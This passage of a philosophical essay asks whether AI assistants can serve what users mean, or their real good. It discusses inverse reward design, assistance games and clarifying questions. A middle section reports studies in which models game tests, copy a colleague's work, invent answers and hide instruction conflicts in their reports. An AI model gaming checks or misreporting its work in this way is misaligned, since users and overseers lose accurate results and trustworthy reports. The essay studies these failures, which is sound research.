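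He also acknowledges that, in practice, AI would have to align with "some set of beliefs about value, not with value itself". The same is true of interests. A system built to promote Helen's real good would promote what its designers, or a panel of psychologists, believed was good for her. They may know more about her good than she does, but they can have a conception gap too.

In *Happiness maximizer*, Yudkowsky describes a similar series of proposals. One early idea was to train a system to recognise pictures of smiling people and treat those pictures as rewards. When someone explains what would go wrong, the proposal changes from smiling faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to doing what people mean. The change from smiles to pleasure replaces a poor measure with a better one, and the change from pleasure to happiness corrects a conception of the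 good. But the last step can undo that correction, because a system that does what Helen means will go back to maximising her pleasure.

### Do systems know what their users meant?

Researchers can test for wording gaps because they know what they meant by their own tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines specification gaming as an action that scores highly on an evaluation function but that a model's developers or users did not intend. In one test, a model has to complete a set of tasks, but the file for one of them is empty, and the checking code only looks for an answer in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary of an article that didn't exist. In another test, a model can reach its sales quota by recording a colleague's sale as its own.

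All the models tested gamed the specification in most of the eight settings. In four pairs of models, the one that had received extra reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning gamed the specification between 32% and 170% more often than the other.

A wording gap can also make it hard to say how capable a system is. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it can complete in half of its attempts. METR counted exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with this model than with any other public model it had tested using the same software.

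METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimated time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, but removed all the data for several informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

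Roughly, the highest estimate measures success at the specified objective, which was to pass the checks, and the lowest measures success at the intended outcome. The two would be close for a model that rarely cheated. Measurement was still difficult in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

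There is evidence that models often cheat despite understanding their users quite well. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) summarises earlier work in which METR monitored models' written reasoning and found that they were aware that cheating went against their users' intentions, but cheated anyway. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes models that acknowledged the rules of a game before breaking them and explicitly dismissed the legitimate alternatives. Models that broke the rules once almost always did so again, which makes accidents an unlikely explanation.

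In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5 to design a protein so that a manager could assess its abilities. After several of its designs failed, the model wrote that it shouldn't look at or copy a colleague's submitted work, but in its next step it opened the colleague's file.

However, a model can notice that two instructions conflict without knowing which one the user cares about. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, gave five models 20 small coding tasks in which one test contradicted the specification. In one task, the specification said to ignore punctuation when checking for palindromes, but a test required the program to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions said to follow the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed.

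Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated in 86%, 69% and 65% of episodes. They recognised the conflict between the specification and the tests in their reasoning in 95% of episodes, but clearly disclosed it in their reports in only 27%. Ozer and Nti then added a sentence saying that the specification takes priority over the tests, and no model cheated in 280 further episodes. This suggests that unclear instructions caused much of the cheating, but it doesn't explain why the models so often failed to disclose the conflict, since an agent that doesn't know which instruction matters can say so in its report.

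Clearer instructions don't always work so well. Phan and colleagues avoided obvious contradictions and used contexts, such as a job interview, that made it plain they expected honest work. Overall cheating scores still ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work could reduce cheating substantially, but didn't reliably prevent it. The rates depend heavily on the model and the test. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, which includes newer models, found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

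A model that recognises what its user meant but still pursues the score resembles Helen's fixed-measure assistant, though it may only have learned a habit of passing tests.

### How could anyone test for Helen's mistake?

These experiments don't show what a system would do about a conception gap, because they treat the task-setter's intentions as correct. An assistant that understood Helen and filled her diary with swims would pass every test of this kind. If it recommended medical school instead and her headband score fell, it would count as having done badly, but not as having gamed the specification, because gaming as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues define it requires a high score.

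CheatBench's test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, comes closer. Phan and colleagues ask a model to estimate the probability of an event, with and without information about what the user believes or hopes, and measure how far the estimate moves towards the user's view. A sycophantic model might become more confident that happiness is pleasure just because Helen thinks so, and would then be unlikely to correct her. But the user in the test has asked for the model's best estimate, so a model that flatters the user still fails to do what the user intended.

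To test for a conception gap, researchers would need an objective-setter who means exactly what she says but is wrong about her good. They would also need a standard of her good that didn't come from her. People disagree about that standard for happiness, so it would be easier to start with health. Suppose Leo and Joan each sincerely ask a system to help them get leaner. Leo mistakes leanness for health, while Joan puts racing before her health. If blood tests show that both are malnourished, the system should tell Leo that he is wrong about health. Joan may want to see her results too, but they don't show that she is wrong about health.

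A system that responded to Leo and Joan in the same way would miss the difference between a mistaken conception and a different goal. The researchers would have to establish that difference first. They could ask them both beforehand what would change their minds, although people aren't very good at predicting this.

They would also have to decide what counts as passing. The assistant might explain its doubts about pleasure to Helen, see her shrug, and carry on booking swims. It has been perfectly faithful if her goal is pleasure, but if her goal is happiness, it has respected her decision without yet helping her get what she wants. The separationist would give it one mark for serving her goal and another for looking after her good.

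The researchers might wait ten years and let Helen judge. If she said at forty that she had been wrong about happiness, this would not necessarily vindicate an assistant that had told her so at thirty, because a sufficiently persuasive assistant could have talked her into that view, and might have talked her into wanting spoons just as easily.

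## Can a system be built to pursue what was meant?

The best-guess assistant used Helen's headband score only as evidence of her good. Researchers have been working on systems like this for about a decade, mostly with Midas's problem in mind rather than Helen's. They usually assume that people know what they want but have trouble saying it.

### Treating the stated objective as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She writes a reward function for this and tests it on ground that contains only dirt and grass. Later the robot has to cross a place with lava, and its reward function does not penalise driving straight through. Alice would have penalised lava if she had thought of it, but the penalty would have made no difference in her tests,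 so leaving it out is no evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

Inverse reward design means working backwards from the objective that Alice stated to the objectives she might really have had, given the situations she was thinking about. In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

P(w | s, M) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·f(s)) / Z(w)

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the symbols have these meanings:

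- s is the objective that the designer stated, and M is the environment she had in mind when she stated it.
- w is a candidate for her true objective, written as a list of weights on features such as time taken or grass crossed.
- P(w) is the probability of w before the robot takes her statement into account, and P(w | s, M) is its probability afterwards.
- f(s) lists how much of each feature she would expect on average if the robot pursued s in M. Multiplying these amounts by the weights in w and adding them up gives w·f(s), which is how good that behaviour would be by the standard of w.
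- β is how good the designer is at choosing objectives. If β is 0, her choice tells the robot nothing.
- Z(w) is the total of exp(β w·f(s′)) over every objective s′ that she could have stated. Dividing by it means that s counts in favour of w only if s serves w better than the alternatives would have done.

Suppose Helen wrote "maximise my pleasure" while thinking only about whether to spend free afternoons swimming with friends or lying in bed. Swimming is better for both her pleasure and her flourishing, so either objective would have produced the same plan. The assistant therefore can't infer from her wording which one she wants. If it thought there was a 0.4 probability that she wanted pleasure before reading her instruction, it should still think so afterwards.

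Suppose Helen had also been thinking about medicine, and that the plans score as before: 10 for pleasure and 2 for worthwhile activity if she swims, and 4 and 9 if she goes back to medicine. If the assistant always picks the best plan for the stated objective, these are the only two objectives she could have stated, and β is 1, then her stating pleasure raises the probability that it is her true objective from 40% to about 99.9%. But Helen would state pleasure even if she wanted a flourishing life, because she thinks that happiness is pleasure. Under the formula this is very unlikely, because errors are modeled as slips, which become rarer the worse they serve the true objective. Her sincere error therefore counts as very strong evidence that she is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer's errors is simple, and they hoped to extend it to systematic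 ones.

The method works quite well for slips. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested it on Lavaland, a simulated grid whose training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass and whose test maps were 5% lava. Their robot drew a sample of possible true objectives and chose the route with the best worst-case result across them. It touched lava much less often than a robot that took the stated objective literally. In one version, one sensor read lava as the target and another read it as grass, and their robot headed for the place that both sensors read as the target. Both robots did worse when they had to rely on a classifier trained to recognise only dirt, grass and targets.

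Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot this cautious will also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggested that it should ask the designer further questions. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) presents a method along these lines. It trains a system on the objective a person wrote, collects preferences between that system's behaviour and a reference system's, and corrects the objective only where the objective gave too much reward. On standard tests of reward hacking, this did much better than learning an objective from preferences alone. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) instead trains a system against a set of objectives that all correlate well enough with the true one.

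Either method might have saved Midas. But Helen at thirty, shown a year of swimming and a year of night shifts, would prefer the swimming, so the repaired objective would still be pleasure.

### Games in which only the person knows the goal

An assistance game includes the person as a second player. In the version that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defined, a human and a robot both observe the state of the world, s, and choose actions, a_H and a_R. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value it might have. The best pair of strategies is the one that maximises the expected value of

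Σ γᵗ R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)

where t numbers the rounds and γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much later rewards count. The robot doesn't take over the human's desires. If it sees that she wants coffee in the morning, it should help her get coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

Since both players get the same reward, the human has a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a human and a robot making office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the human and each staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she were working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that started with no information about θ, and that treated her as if she were working alone, would then estimate θ at about 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes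 one of each instead, she loses 0.02 but can show a suitably designed robot that she is almost indifferent, and it will then make 50 of each, worth 50.

A robot that ignores this kind of teaching can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example with building blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the human and the robot each add one more. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human wants the wide shape, but the robot gives it a probability of only 0.2. She puts her block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone would do that half the time, so the probability of the wide shape rises only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), or one third, and the robot puts its block on top, which spoils the shape. She couldn't have prevented this, because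 putting her own block on top would have spoiled it too.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show that a robot can avoid the problem by interpreting the human's move as a message. If she had wanted the tall shape, she would have put her block on top, because that move rules out the wide one. If she puts it at the side, the robot can therefore infer that she wants the wide shape, however unlikely it had thought that was. In games where the human loses nothing by sending such a message, one round of this reasoning is enough to reach the best possible result.

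Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for a few possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a player build a house in the block-building game Minecraft. Only the player can see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. The assistant uses a neural network to predict the plan and the player's next moves, then searches for helpful actions. In a study with human players, it significantly reduced the number of actions they needed. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. If it built a wall too high and the player removed a block or two, it removed the other extra blocks.

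These games let an assistant learn a goal that someone has trouble stating, but they assume that a player knows the goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) allows a person's preferences to change from round to round, but only in a sequence fixed before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence them. This setup excludes both an assistant that talks Helen into wanting spoons and one that helps her see what happiness is.

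*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that people know what they want. In its model, a person chooses repeatedly among options and learns how rewarding each one is only by trying it. The robot sees the choices but not the rewards. People who choose better on their own don't always do better with the robot's help, because that help also depends on how much their choices reveal about the rewards they have received. This approach would suit someone who wasn't sure which sport she enjoyed, but it wouldn't help Helen, who already knows.

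### Is it worth asking Helen?

Helen asks her assistant for as much pleasure as possible. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.4 to her goal being pleasure and 0.6 to it being a flourishing life. It could make ordinary improvements, such as finding better pools and livelier lunches, or build a machine that would give her intense pleasure and take up most of her time.

| | If her goal is pleasure | If her goal is a flourishing life |
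|---|---|---|
| Ordinary improvements | 6 | 6 |
| Pleasure machine | 10 | 0 |

It could also ask her which she wants, at a cost of 1 for the trouble. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats clarifying questions in a similar way, subtracting the costs to the user of reading a question, writing an answer or getting the wrong help. If Helen's answer will be accurate, the expected values are:

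ordinary improvements: 6

pleasure machine: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4

asking: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6 − 1 = 6.6

So the assistant should ask, and build the machine only if she says "pleasure".

But Helen might say "pleasure" even if her goal is a flourishing life, because she thinks that a flourishing life is a pleasant one. Let q be the probability that she gives this answer when flourishing is her goal. An assistant that acts on her answer will then build the machine by mistake with probability 0.6q, and asking is worth

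0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (1 − q) × 6 − 1 = 6.6 − 3.6q

This is more than 6 only if q is less than 1/6. At thirty, Helen would almost certainly say "pleasure", so q is close to 1 and asking is worth about 3. The assistant would do better to make the ordinary improvements without asking.

The assistant could also treat her answer as evidence instead of an order. After she says "pleasure", the probability that pleasure is her goal is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6q). The machine is the better choice only if this probability is above 0.6, which requires q to be below 4/9. If q is 0.3, the assistant should act on her answer if she volunteers it, but asking for it isn't worth the trouble. If q is above 4/9, the assistant should not build the machine whatever she says.

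In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish deciding what one's goals are from conveying them to a machine. Asking Helen what she meant corrects mistakes in conveying her goals, but not a sincere mistake about her good, since the same mistake produces both her request and her answer.

The three accounts of final goals disagree about what q could be. A descriptivist who takes Helen's sincere description as final holds that q is 0, because she can't sincerely say "pleasure" when her goal is something else. Asking would then always be worth 6.6 on these figures. A defender of the real-good account thinks q could be very high. A separationist would want one table for her goal and another for her good, and the machine might rank best in the first and worst in the second.

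It might help more to describe an afternoon in the machine to Helen, or show her the article that changed her mind at forty, than to ask her what she wants from life. If this reduced q to 0.1, the exchange would be worth 7.24 minus the burden it placed on her, so it would be worth having if that burden were below 1.24. The stubborn Helen might read the article and still ask for the machine, but in her case this would not be a mistake about her goal.

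### What Helen's behaviour leaves open

Watching what Helen does, instead of asking her, may not show the assistant what she wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a "planner", which turns what she wants into action with whatever errors and biases she has. The assistant sees only the behaviour. Helen's swimming could come from a wish for pleasure and a good planner, or from a wish to flourish and a planner that mistakes pleasure for flourishing. It could even come from a wish to avoid pleasure and a planner that chooses whatever least satisfies that wish.

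Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation of Helen's behaviour doesn't help, because some very simple explanations are absurd. In one, she wants nothing at all, and her planner makes her behave as she does regardless. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, for its own sake. Both can be about as short as a bare description of her behaviour, while a sensible account of her wishes and errors has to contain more. We can also reverse both the reward function and the planner in any sensible account to get one that is almost as simple and predicts her behaviour equally well. These claims depend on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, so they call some of them only "semi-formal".

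Watching Helen for longer won't show whether she corrected a belief or acquired a new desire when she read the article. The assistant is already assumed to know what she would do in every situation in its model, including what she does after reading the article, and even that isn't enough to tell.

An assistant therefore needs some assumptions about which mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions "normative" and say that nobody can deduce them from observations alone. But people understand one another and often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. Davidson's interpreter relies on similar ones. Their result is a good objection to the claim that a machine can read people's goals straight from the data, but a much weaker objection to a machine that starts from ordinary human assumptions and makes them explicit.

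Developers could try to build such assumptions into training. Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models on assistance games in which one model plays a user with a written task. Another model reads the task and judges whether the assistant completed it, so the assistant would gain nothing by fooling the user. Some simulated users could, like Helen, ask for pleasure when their written task says that they want to live well. An assistant might learn from them that people can be sincere and mistaken. But somebody would have to decide how many users make this mistake and what living well means in their tasks, and the assistant would learn that person's conception of the good.

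Petersen describes another risk for systems that revise their guesses about a goal, which he calls "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking. Someone who can't reach the grapes may decide she never wanted them, and a system that can adjust its idea of the goal may similarly drift towards a version that is easier to achieve. Pleasure is much easier to supply than a flourishing life, so Helen's assistant might find reasons to believe pleasure was what she wanted.

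### Guidance and imposition

Suppose the assistant is fairly sure, on good evidence, that Helen would flourish as a doctor. It could stop booking her swims, or keep filling her diary with hospital visits. Either would be paternalistic, because the assistant would be directing her life for her own good without her agreement. It would also be risky, because the assistant's confidence depends on assumptions about her errors that may be wrong.

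In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that when a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot that infers and acts on her underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows her literal orders. But they also find that the first robot performs worse if it misjudges what she cares about or how rational she is. They recommend that robots decide intelligently when to obey and err on the side of obedience.

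Two AI companies have published their own answers. In the constitution for its Claude models, released in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally and to consider the "final goals" behind them. Here the phrase means what a person wants a request to achieve, which is more modest than what philosophers mean by it. For example, someone who asks Claude to fix one bug presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. Anthropic also asks Claude to respect people's right to decide how to live, and to care about their long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

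OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 editions, also tells models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the model should briefly say so and then respect the user's decision. This advice starts from the user's existing goals, whereas the constitution makes well-being a separate consideration. In practice, Helen's assistant would probably behave much the same under either document. It would tell her about its doubts, and if she dismissed them, it would go back to booking swims.

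In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose that AI systems should remain safe but also actively support flourishing, which they take to include health, meaning, character and close relationships. The group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They argue that work on alignment has concentrated on preventing harm, as psychology once concentrated on mental illness, and that a system can satisfy a long list of safety rules while flattering and distracting its users.

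Laukkonen and colleagues see that this could turn into paternalism, particularly if a system's values are hidden or it treats well-being as a single quantity to maximise. They therefore want flourishing to be "user-authored". They distinguish consented guidance, in which a person authorises a system to help her act in line with her higher-order goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else sets or enforces those goals. They also think people who want a system that simply follows instructions should be able to choose one.

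This works very well for some versions of Helen. At thirty she could tell her assistant, "I want to be happy, and I think that means pleasure, but tell me if you come to think I'm wrong." The assistant could then show her the article without overstepping. This would require less of her than coherent extrapolated volition, since it would depend on what she agrees to now rather than on what a wiser Helen would have wanted. The stubborn Helen could choose the assistant that just books swims.

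But the Helen who hasn't yet changed her mind might choose that assistant too. She is confident that happiness is pleasure and may see no point in a second opinion. If so, she has authored a plan that won't make her flourish, and the assistant can't give full weight to both her authorship and her flourishing. Laukkonen and colleagues leave the decision with her. That seems right for choices about swims and lunches, partly because she can still change her mind at forty.

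Deferring to what Helen says is less obviously right when she asks for a pleasure machine that would leave her unable to reconsider. Someone who favors deference will reply that adults make irreversible choices all the time, such as having children, and don't usually need an assistant's permission. An assistant could respect this and still decline to build the machine, just as a friend can refuse to help someone get a tattoo without stopping them from finding a tattooist. Helen would be free to look elsewhere, unless every other assistant had learned the same view of the good life and also refused.
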